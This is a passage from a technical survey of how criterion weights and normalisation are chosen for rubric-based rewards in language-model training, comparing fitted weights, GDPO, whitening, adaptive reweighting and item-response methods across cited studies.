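z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

p = softmax((V + Vᵃ)[1; z₂])

where x is the list of probabilities and the added 1 allows for a constant. All raters share W₁, W₂ and V, while the matrices marked a hold rater a's deviations from them. The softmax function turns the output into probabilities for that rater's possible answers, and the predicted rating is their average. Training first fitted the raters' answers to all nine questions, then only their satisfaction ratings.

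The training data came from 250 simulated conversations, each rated by three people from a pool of 24. After a quality check, 741 sets of ratings remained, about 31 per person. Thirteen of the raters later held 223 real conversations with the assistants and rated those too. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting satisfaction:

| Prediction | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
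|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5's most probable satisfaction rating | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| Average of GPT-3.5's satisfaction probabilities | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Network given the satisfaction question only | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Network given all nine questions | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly about satisfaction produced a larger error than always guessing the average. Adding the eight specific questions halved the error. On the real conversations, removing the rater-specific parameters raised the error from 0.42 to 0.60, more than removing any single question did. Removing the question about redundancy did not change the error.

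The errors are hard to reconcile with Hashemi and colleagues' correlations of only 0.40 on simulated conversations and 0.35 on real ones. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.82, predictions that correlate with them at 0.40 can't have an error below 0.75. Both the errors and the correlations could be right if the correlations came from smaller groups of ratings, such as one rater's, but they describe the correlations as measuring how well the predictions rank all conversations and raters together. Both measures favour the full network over the baselines, so that comparison is more reliable than the absolute level of accuracy.

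Better criterion scores would probably help more than a better network. When the researchers gave the network each rater's own answers to the eight specific questions, the error on real conversations fell to 0.29 and the correlation rose to 0.72.

A developer who uses the predictions as a training reward must decide whose satisfaction to predict. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratings predicted for a set of trusted raters. They did not train a policy this way or test whether the predictions show which of several similar answers is better, as a GRPO reward must.

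### Ten judges and fourteen simulated raters

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared several ways of combining scores from ten language-model judges. Each judge had a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness, so each score corresponds to one criterion. The data were 2,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, with a fifth held back for testing.

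| Combination | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

The additive model replaces each weight with a smooth curve, so going from 1 to 2 on truthfulness can count for more than going from 3 to 4. The neural network can also represent interactions between qualities, but modelling these interactions brought almost no improvement.

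Even the advantage over the mean may be smaller than it looks. R² falls when predictions are on the wrong scale, even if their order is perfect. The linear regression closed more than half of the gap between the mean and the neural network, but its only input appears to have been the mean of the ten scores, or one judge's score. If so, it kept the equal weights and corrected only the scale and offset. Scale and offset don't affect GRPO, so that part of the gain would not improve a training reward.

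No people rated these answers. A language model played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, and the target for each answer was the rating of one persona chosen at random. The results depended heavily on which ratings the combination had to predict:

| Target ratings | R² |
|---|---|
| Child persona | 0.442 |
| A random persona for each answer | 0.575 |
| GPT-4's original UltraFeedback ratings | 0.625 |
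| Student persona | 0.693 |
| Average of all 14 personas | 0.695 |

The difference between the child and the student is about three times the difference between the neural network and the simple mean. Sprejer and colleagues think some personas may simply rate more consistently than others. They also acknowledge that it is circular to use language models both as judges and as the raters whose preferences the judges should predict. The study therefore shows that a fitted model can recover some of a simulated rater's preferences, but leaves open how well it would recover those of people.

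### Smaller errors without a better ranking

The same problem of scale affects Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*. Their method corrects a single judge's overall score and does not combine criteria. The judge first writes an explanation e and gives a score b. The method converts the explanation into a list of numbers φ(e), called an embedding, and predicts the human rating as

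θ · φ(e) + βb + c

where least squares determines θ, β and c. For preference labels, a logistic version uses the difference between the embeddings of two explanations. A penalty keeps the many weights in θ small.

On a set of human-rated summaries, the correction reduced the mean squared error of Prometheus, an open model trained as a judge, from 6.35 to 2.63 on a seven-point scale. However, its rank correlation with the human ratings fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.292. On HelpSteer2, the rank correlation rose from 0.152 to 0.244. The method can therefore improve the ranking too, but a lower error is not evidence of a better ranking.

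Results on pairs were also mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, pairwise accuracy rose from 61.5% to 80.0% on Offset Bias, a synthetic dataset in which the worse answers are fluent but contain serious errors. On Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the rankings, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.5%. Neither dataset's labels come from people, so neither directly tests agreement with human preference.

### Weights that change with the prompt

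A single set of weights applies equally to a maths problem and a request for dangerous information. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that computes new weights for every prompt. It uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an output layer that predicts ratings on 19 qualities, learned from eight datasets. A separate gating network takes the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

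The weights depend only on the prompt, so all rollouts for a prompt share them. Within a GRPO group, the reward is still an ordinary weighted sum.

Most of the 19 predicted ratings rose with an answer's verbosity, and non-negative weights could not cancel that out. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k r_verbosity

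They chose λ_k so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This removes any credit for padding, but if more thorough answers tend to be longer, it also removes some credit they deserve.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model it was built on. The 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model scored 89.3 on the same version of the benchmark, which included a fifth category. ArmoRM's gain over its base model doesn't show how much changing weights helped, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings that weren't used to train the base model. In a later test, described below, a similar gating network did only slightly better than equal weights.

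### Fitting weights to a written policy

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted weights to rankings derived from rules. They worked at OpenAI, where they wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. They broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the total reward was

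R = R_helpfulness + Σ_k w_k φ_k

where R_helpfulness comes from an ordinary reward model and φ_k is mostly one of these probabilities. Prompts that called for a firm refusal had 20 such features, and prompts that the model should answer had 18.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write answers of known quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the model might write a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and an answer containing the forbidden content. The safety policy determines how these answers rank, so no person has to compare them. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. The grader's average accuracy ranged from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

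The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness. A model trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7, and one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. These weights make the reward follow OpenAI's policy, which readers may not agree with.

Later researchers applied the fitting procedure to rubrics. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* follows it to train a small network that takes the judge's scores and the type of each criterion and produces one positive weight per criterion. Because the type is an input, the network can assign weights to criteria absent from its training data.

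### ENCORE and the entropy of ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without fitting them to labels, and argue that a Bradley-Terry fit would produce a similar result. They had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, from 0 to 1. For each rule they calculated the entropy of the ratings,

H_k = −Σ_z p_k(z) log p_k(z)

where p_k(z) is the share of answers that received rating z. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred, with correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore uses the weights

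w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ)

with τ = 2. Suppose one rule gives 90% of answers a 1 and the rest a 0, while another spreads its ratings evenly over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With natural logarithms, their entropies are 0.33 and 2.40, so their weights are 0.74 and 0.26.

The theoretical argument concerns the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which determines how the weights move during fitting. For rule k it is

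∂L/∂w_k = Σ_i D_i [s_k(A_i) − s_k(B_i)]

where A_i and B_i are the two answers in pair i, and D_i depends on the label and the current rewards. If the rule's scores are unrelated to which answer people prefer, positive and negative terms roughly cancel. A weight that starts near zero then stays there.

This shows that the fit ignores uninformative rules, which isn't quite the claim about entropy. The full proof, given by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in an earlier and longer version, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, assumes that a rule with high entropy is guessing at random. But a rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0.6 to 1 for preferred answers and from 0 to 0.4 for rejected ones. Its entropy would be almost as high as possible, yet it would rank every pair correctly. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although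 it can't distinguish any answers. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the observed correlations, which come from ten or twenty safety rules on two datasets.

On RewardBench's safety questions, ENCORE scored 88.5, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's. Nearly all of ENCORE's lead over equal weights came from one of the five question sets, where it scored 91.9 and equal weights scored 79.4. With a different base model, random weights scored 80.6 and equal weights 77.7, a difference almost as large as ENCORE's lead in the main test. ENCORE's score of 83.1 in that second test may be a mistake, because its five component scores are identical to those of another experiment in the longer version of the paper, where they average 87.3.

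### How much fitting gains over equal weights

The most direct comparison comes from Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, a benchmark of 69 writing tasks from online retail. Three language models scored answers on up to 37 shared criteria, and retail workers compared pairs of answers. The researchers minimised a hinge loss,

Σ_i max(0, 1 − Σ_k w_k d_ik)²

which stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by 1. They allowed no negative weights. They first fitted one set of weights to all tasks, then a set for each category with a penalty for straying from the overall weights, and then a set for each task with a penalty for straying from its category's. A task with few labels thus stays close to its category, and one with many can develop its own weights.

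| Weights | Agreement with people on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Equal | 82.5% |
| One fitted set | 85.2% |
| One set per category | 87.1% |
| One set per task | 89.0% |
| LLM-Rubric's network, reproduced | 86.3% |

Using a single set of fitted weights for all tasks corrected fewer than three pairs in a hundred, and adapting the weights to each task produced a larger gain. The fitted weights gave most importance to content in customer service, to style in user reviews and to format in food delivery recommendations, which the app displays in a fixed layout. Liang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, so the percentages would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, where annotators disagree more often.

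Some of this gain may be available without human labels. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare the importance of each pair of criteria in a rubric and turns the answers into weights. These weights improved pairwise accuracy over equal weights by 5.79% in the best case. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how it combined them. An alternative weighting gained just 0.27 percentage points with one judge and nothing with another. *AGORA* (2026) weights several judges by their estimated reliability, and its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.006 to 0.016 higher than that of the best simple weighting.

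Fitted weights seem to work better than telling the judge what matters. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), they beat a rubric with the same six attributes by 1.75 to 2.80 points.

Improving the scores can help more than fitting the weights. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge while keeping the same weights raised the share of perfectly ranked prompts on PointRubric by almost ten percentage points.

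### How many labels a fit needs

The number of labels needed depends on how precisely the weights have to be known. In the logistic example with two criteria, 30 judgements gave correctness a share of 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.05. The data are compatible with shares from about 0.54 to 0.75, a range that includes 0.625, the threshold above which A beats B. It would take roughly 700 judgements of the same three pairs to place the share two standard errors above that threshold. For most other pairs, the exact share wouldn't matter.

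Published fits have worked with modest numbers of human labels. Hashemi and colleagues found that their network did reasonably well with a fifth of the training data, about 150 sets of ratings, and improved little after 80%. Sahoo and colleagues' corrected judges beat the originals on their main measures with as few as 68 labels on one dataset and 839 on another. With too few labels, equal weights can predict better than fitted ones, as Dawes found in three of four problems.

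Weights are harder to fit when rubrics are written separately for each prompt. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq of bicarbonate" appears in only one rubric, so a developer can't estimate its weight from other prompts. All the fits above avoid this problem by reusing a fixed list of criteria. For prompt-specific rubrics, a developer could fit one weight for each category of importance or, as in the network based on the method of Mu and colleagues, predict a weight from the type of criterion.

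### Whether fitted weights carry over

Liang and colleagues report that their weights also beat equal weights on tasks left out of the fit. But the differences between their categories suggest limits to how well the weights transfer, since weights learned from food delivery would overemphasize format in a customer service reply. LLM-Rubric's network performed nearly as well on real conversations as on simulated ones, but the topic and the pool of raters stayed the same.

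Fitted weights are also specific to one judge, because they compensate for the spread and reliability of its scores as well as reflecting what people value. A developer who changes judges may therefore need to refit the weights, even if people's preferences haven't changed. Training can also make the weights outdated by changing the answers the judge scores.

### Learning the raters' mistakes

Fitted weights reproduce the raters' preferences, including those they had no good reason for. In one of OpenAI's experiments, Mu and colleagues found that some annotators favoured answers to messages about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Weights fitted to their choices would reward the hotline number for users in every country. Length is a more common example. People in the PRISM dataset rated longer answers higher, so a fit may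 give extra weight to a criterion such as thoroughness only because it rises with length.

More labels reduce random mistakes but not shared ones. Sprejer and colleagues tested this by corrupting some of their simulated ratings. With random noise in 30% of the ratings, R² stayed above 0.50. When half of the ratings were consistently too high, consistently too low, or compressed toward the middle of the scale, R² fell below 0.40.

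Harmlessness was among the three qualities that contributed least to their additive model's predictions, possibly because few of the 2,000 answers were harmful, so harmlessness scores could explain little of the difference between ratings. A reward fitted this way would penalize a policy only slightly for writing a harmful answer, even if every rater would have objected to it.

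## Weights and scaling adjusted during training

Weights chosen before training stay the same while the policy's answers change. Suppose a rubric gives safety a weight of 5, completeness 3 and formatting 2, and all 16 rollouts for a prompt are safe. Safety then adds 0.5 to every reward, and GRPO removes that 0.5 when it subtracts the group's average reward. The advantages are the same as if the rubric contained only completeness and formatting, with weights of 3 and 2. Safety also drops out if all 16 rollouts are unsafe, so the policy gets no training signal about safety on prompts where it always answers unsafely, even though safety has the highest weight.

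Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often a criterion receives the same verdict for every answer in a group. Two models wrote groups of answers to 1,300 prompts before any training on the rubrics. Verdicts were identical within a group for roughly half of the criteria, and these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight. The human-assigned weights were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied. Yazdani and colleagues found identical verdicts across a group's answers on 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy.

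In plain GRPO, the weight on a criterion whose scores no longer vary adds nothing to the training signal, but it doesn't weaken the signal either. Redistributing that weight to the other criteria in proportion to their own weights would enlarge all the reward differences equally, and dividing by the standard deviation would undo that. Adjusting the weights matters only if it changes the balance among the criteria that still vary.

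### Normalising each criterion before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes that balance by moving one step of the calculation. For example, suppose each group has two rollouts, scored with two yes-or-no rewards. In one group, the first rollout meets neither criterion and the second meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first rollout again meets neither but the second meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

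| Total rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages in GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GRPO adds first and then normalises, which erases the difference between winning by one criterion and winning by two. (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, so two rollouts get ±0.71 and not ±1.) GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each criterion within the group and then adds:

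A_ik = (r_ik − mean of criterion k) / (standard deviation of criterion k)

A_i = Σ_k w_k A_ik

Here r_ik is rollout i's score on criterion k. A criterion with no variation contributes zero. In the second group, the two criteria contribute ±0.71 each, for a total of ±1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums again across all prompts in the training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of criteria.

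GDPO can still miss differences between rollouts. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts, two that meet only the first criterion and one that meets only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the normalised scores on the two criteria are exact opposites, so they cancel and the advantages are still zero.

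Separate normalisation also gives rare failures more influence. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass a safety criterion, the unsafe one gets nearly −4 for safety, while a rollout that fails a formatting criterion that eight rollouts pass gets about −1. A developer may want this for safety, but if all 16 rollouts are safe and the judge wrongly fails one, that rollout gets the same large penalty.

GDPO did better than GRPO on most of the paper's measures. On a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and produced correctly formatted output in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five runs. When the division by the standard deviation was simply left out, the policy never learned the format.

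In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of problems from the AIME competition, and 91.5% of its answers were too long. After GRPO, it solved 23.1%, and 10.8% of its answers were too long. After GDPO, it solved 29.4%, and 6.5% were too long, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy on these problems. On coding tasks with three rewards, code from the two policies passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO policy's code crashed or failed to compile less often.

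Programs calculated all these rewards by comparing tool calls with a reference, checking final answers, running code and counting tokens, so the experiments don't show what happens when separate normalisation magnifies a judge's errors. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GDPO on open-ended prompts with a language model as the judge. One model averaged 55.6 on four benchmarks after training with GDPO and 54.8 with GRPO, and another averaged 38.3 with both. The GRPO runs used a single overall rating instead of criterion scores, so normalisation was not the only difference.

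### When one reward is much easier

Liu and colleagues also found that an easy reward can dominate training over a wide range of weights. In the mathematics experiment, with both GRPO and GDPO, the policy learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. A policy can shorten an answer more easily than it can correct a wrong one, so even a modest reward for brevity changes its behaviour. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, a form of gate, relaxed the limit more effectively than lowering the weight.

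### Whitening correlated rewards

GDPO gives every criterion the same spread, but it still counts the same information twice when criteria correlate. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, propose removing the correlation before adding. Their method normalises each reward over the whole batch and estimates the correlation matrix C, which holds the correlation between every two rewards. The advantage, before a final rescaling, is

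A_i = wᵀ C^(−1/2) a_i

where w lists the weights and a_i lists rollout i's normalised rewards. Multiplying by C^(−1/2), which statisticians call whitening, produces uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the original rewards. The weights then apply to those components.

With two rewards that correlate at ρ, the method amounts to an ordinary weighted sum with new weights:

v₁ = p w₁ − q w₂ and v₂ = p w₂ − q w₁

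p = ½ [1/√(1 − ρ) + 1/√(1 + ρ)] and q = ½ [1/√(1 − ρ) − 1/√(1 + ρ)]

Each reward loses some weight because of its overlap with the other. If w₁ is larger than w₂, the second reward's new weight is negative whenever

ρ > 2 w₁ w₂ / (w₁² + w₂²)

For original weights of 1 and 0.3, that threshold is 0.55:

| Correlation | New weight on first reward | New weight on second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
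| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

If the second criterion has a negative weight, then of two equally accurate rollouts, the one that scores worse on that criterion gets the larger advantage. This happened when Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model on school math problems, with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. Only correct answers could earn the format reward, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy kept rising. The correlation estimate changes slowly, so the reversal continued for dozens of steps even as the two rewards became less correlated.

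On tool calling, whitening had mixed results:

| Rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, whitening | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

Whitening raised the training reward by 3.8% with three rewards and 3.9% with four, and the reward was higher in all ten paired runs. Accuracy on held-out prompts didn't improve. With four rewards, ordinary GRPO had the highest held-out accuracy, at 0.519, although only two runs per method were scored on held-out prompts. The whitening method also normalises over the batch instead of within each prompt's group, and no experiment with three or four rewards tested the two changes separately. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend whitening for improving held-out accuracy.

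A weight could mean several things. If a weight of 0.3 on length is the value of one point of length reward, correlation between the rewards needs no correction, and GRPO's plain sum already applies the weight correctly. Whitening is appropriate only if the 0.3 is meant to apply to the part of the length reward that is uncorrelated with accuracy. A developer could also want the total's covariance with each normalised reward to equal that reward's weight, which requires replacing the whitening matrix C^(−1/2) with C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the normalised rewards.

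### More weight for criteria the policy still fails

Other methods raise the weight of criteria that the policy has not yet learned. *CompoWorld* (2026) weights each criterion in proportion to λ + (1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that pass it and λ is a constant. With λ = 0.5, this formula gives 0.6 for a criterion with a 90% pass rate and 1.3 for one with a 20% pass rate. A criterion that no rollout passes gets the highest weight but has no effect, because all rollouts score the same on it.

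Such rules also depend on the judge noticing failures. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges often give credit for content missing from the answer, an error they call Vacuous Credit. In one case, a patient asked how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The judge marked this criterion as met even though the answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

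To test how common this is, they took 1,000 rollouts that had received credit on the target criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%, although some edits may have left traces of the required content. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept their verdicts in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Withdrawing one undeserved credit can turn a rollout's advantage from positive to negative. Undeserved credit can also cause a reweighting rule to lower a criterion's weight as if the model had learned it.

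#### MetaRubric

Fan and Yoon's method limits undeserved credit by using the lowest of three judge scores, each from 0 to 1, as the score for each criterion. The judge scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give a criterion score of 0.2.

Training proceeds in stages, and the weights change between them. The method sorts criteria into four levels of severity: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication. It also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as the patient's age, and labels how each criterion changes between the two. Criteria with the same severity and label form a group g, and a criterion's weight is

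w_k = ω_h exp(τ_g)

where ω_h is the base weight for severity level h and τ_g is the group's adjustment. After each stage, a separate grading pass measures L_g, the share of the group's criteria that the policy fails, and the adjustment becomes

τ_g ← τ_g + η (L_g − L̄)

where L̄ is the average error over the groups and η sets the step size. With η = 0.5, a group with an error of 0.6 when the average is 0.4 gains 0.1, which raises its weights by about 11%.

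Three constraints protect the rubric's priorities. Among criteria with the same label, a higher severity level must keep a higher weight. The size of any adjustment τ_g may not exceed the logarithm of the smallest ratio between neighbouring base weights, and the adjustments must average zero. The ordering rule is needed because the size limit alone would not preserve the order. With base weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the limit allows every weight to double or halve, so a should-have criterion could rise to 4 while a must-have criterion fell to 2.

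MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric in all 21 comparisons across three model families and four medical benchmarks. On PubMedQA, which has known answers, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. But training with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, achieved most of that gain without changing the rubric. One model reached 70.0% with GRPO, 76.4% with Dr. GRPO and 76.8% with MetaRubric.

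MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria during training. Keeping both the wording and the weights fixed lowered the score by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, and by 4.4 points on a dental imaging benchmark. Retraining from the start with the final rubric scored 9.0% on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for GRPO with the original rubric. The final rubric may work poorly early in training because it was adapted to mistakes the policy made later. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance could explain some of these differences.

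#### Focal Reward

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the weights for every group of rollouts. The judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores each rollout out of 10 on every criterion. In each pair, the rollout with the higher weighted total gets +1, or +2 for a clear win, and the other gets the negative of that value. A rollout's reward R_i is the sum of these values over its pairs.

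The method uses these rewards to estimate how close each criterion is to being fully met:

P_k = Σ_i ρ_i s_ik / 10, with ρ_i = exp(R_i/T) / Σ_j exp(R_j/T)

where s_ik is rollout i's average score on criterion k and T is a constant. This is an average score in which the better rollouts count more. The new weight is proportional to

w_k (1 − P_k + ε)^γ

where ε is a small constant and γ = 2. A final rescaling keeps the total weight unchanged, and the method then calculates the rewards again from the same scores.

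The shift in weights can be very large. If two criteria start with equal weights and their weighted average scores are 9.5 and 5, the new weights are in the ratio 0.05² to 0.5², or 1 to 100, ignoring ε. A fully learned criterion would lose nearly all its weight, even if the rubric's author considered it the most important.

Huang and colleagues trained three models, starting from either equal criterion weights or weights proposed by GPT-4o. The better of the two Focal Reward versions beat the best fixed rule on all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. On criteria where the 7-billion-parameter model did badly before training, the average score was 5.24 with fixed weights and 5.71 with Focal Reward, while scores on easy criteria hardly changed. The answers were also shorter.

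Continually updating the weights seems to improve results. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Focal Reward averaged 48.6 on four general benchmarks. Keeping the first set of recalculated weights throughout training gave 46.0, about the same as equal weights (46.1).

The two sets of starting weights also became similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical proportions). This suggests that the policy's current weaknesses influenced the final weights more than the stated priorities did, although the similarity is less striking because positive weights tend to have a fairly high cosine similarity anyway.

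### More weight for criteria that separate rollouts

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. After each pass through the training data, it calculates every criterion's pass rate p_j and the spread of its verdicts,

g_j = √(p_j(1 − p_j) + ε)

It divides this by ḡ, the weighted average spread of the criteria in the same category, such as truthfulness or style. The target factor is

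α̂_j = 0.5 + 0.5 g_j / ḡ, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5

and the factor moves a fifth of the way towards it, from α_j to 0.8α_j + 0.2α̂_j. The next pass uses w_j α_j as the criterion's weight. POW3R rescales the weights within each category, so every category keeps an equal share of the total.

Suppose a category has three equally weighted criteria, and of 16 rollouts, all 16 pass the first, 15 pass the second and 8 pass the third. The target factors are 0.67, 0.98 and 1.50. If every factor starts at 1, one update changes them to 0.93, 1.00 and 1.10.

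The direction of this change differs from that of the other methods:

| Rollouts that pass | Share that fail | Spread of verdicts | GDPO's multiplier (1/spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 1.00 | 0 | no effect |
| 1 of 16 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 | no effect |

A rule based on failures gives the most weight to a criterion that 1 of 16 rollouts passes and very little to one that 15 pass. POW3R gives those two criteria equal weight and gives more to one that half of the rollouts pass. GDPO also uses the same multiplier for the first two, but it is larger than the multiplier for the evenly split criterion. POW3R therefore strengthens the influence that the spread of a criterion's scores already has on the reward, while GDPO removes it. Both papers report gains over a plain weighted sum, but on very different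 tasks, so it is not yet clear which approach is better in general.

Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on questions about images and on HealthBench, with three models each and three runs per setting. POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. On the image questions, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% of the rubric's points with fixed weights and 48.8% with POW3R, and the share of answers meeting every required criterion rose from 17.9% to 20.2%. With POW3R, that model also reached the same validation scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

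Nearly half of the average improvement over fixed weights across the six models came from giving each category an equal share, with no changes to the weights during training. In Shen and colleagues' tests, POW3R averaged 53.0, below both GDPO and GRPO with an overall rating. Their rubrics had only three to five criteria per prompt, which leaves little weight to move within a category.

### Item response theory

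Psychologists use item response theory to estimate a person's ability from answers to test questions of varying difficulty. Yazdani and colleagues treat a rollout as the person and the criteria as the questions. In their method, Rubric Response Theory, the probability that rollout i passes criterion j is

P_ij = Φ(a_j (z_i − b_j))

where z_i is the rollout's overall quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a_j determines how sharply that chance rises with quality.

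The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts on a rollout:

z_i = the value of z that maximises Σ_j log P(verdict on criterion j | z) − z² / (2σ²)

The last term keeps estimates from becoming extreme. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the text of the prompt and criterion, so the method can handle rubrics it has not seen. At each training step, the method estimates the quality of every rollout, then adjusts the network to make the observed verdicts more probable given those estimates.

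Suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2, and both a_j and σ are 1. One rollout passes only the easier criterion and another passes only the harder one. Equal weights would give both a reward of 0.5, but their estimated qualities are about 0.4 and 0.6. If the difficulties are −2 and 0 instead, the rollout that passes only the easier criterion gets the higher estimate, −0.4 compared with −0.6, because failing a very easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality.

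Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B trained with the method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than when trained with GRPO and the rubric's own weights, and 0.8 points more than with POW3R. For two other models, the method roughly matched GRPO, with differences of −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had one training run.

The method can also reduce the number of judge calls. It estimates which criteria would be most informative about the current rollouts and has the judge score only those. When it used half of the criteria, its average score stayed within 0.1 points of that of GRPO with rollouts scored on all of them.

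This approach assumes that the criteria measure one shared quality. Differences in estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between verdicts, so the assumption holds fairly well on these datasets. It is less suited to a rubric that trades correctness against clarity than to one whose criteria list the parts of a correct solution. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

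### Useful weights and intended weights

A criterion can be useful for learning because rollouts differ on it, even if people care little about it. Tyagi and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They treat the adjusted weights as a temporary training aid, while the rubric's original weights still define a good answer. Their argument holds when a policy can improve on every criterion at once. If the policy improves on a criterion it hasn't yet learned without getting worse on one it has, its score under the original weights rises too.

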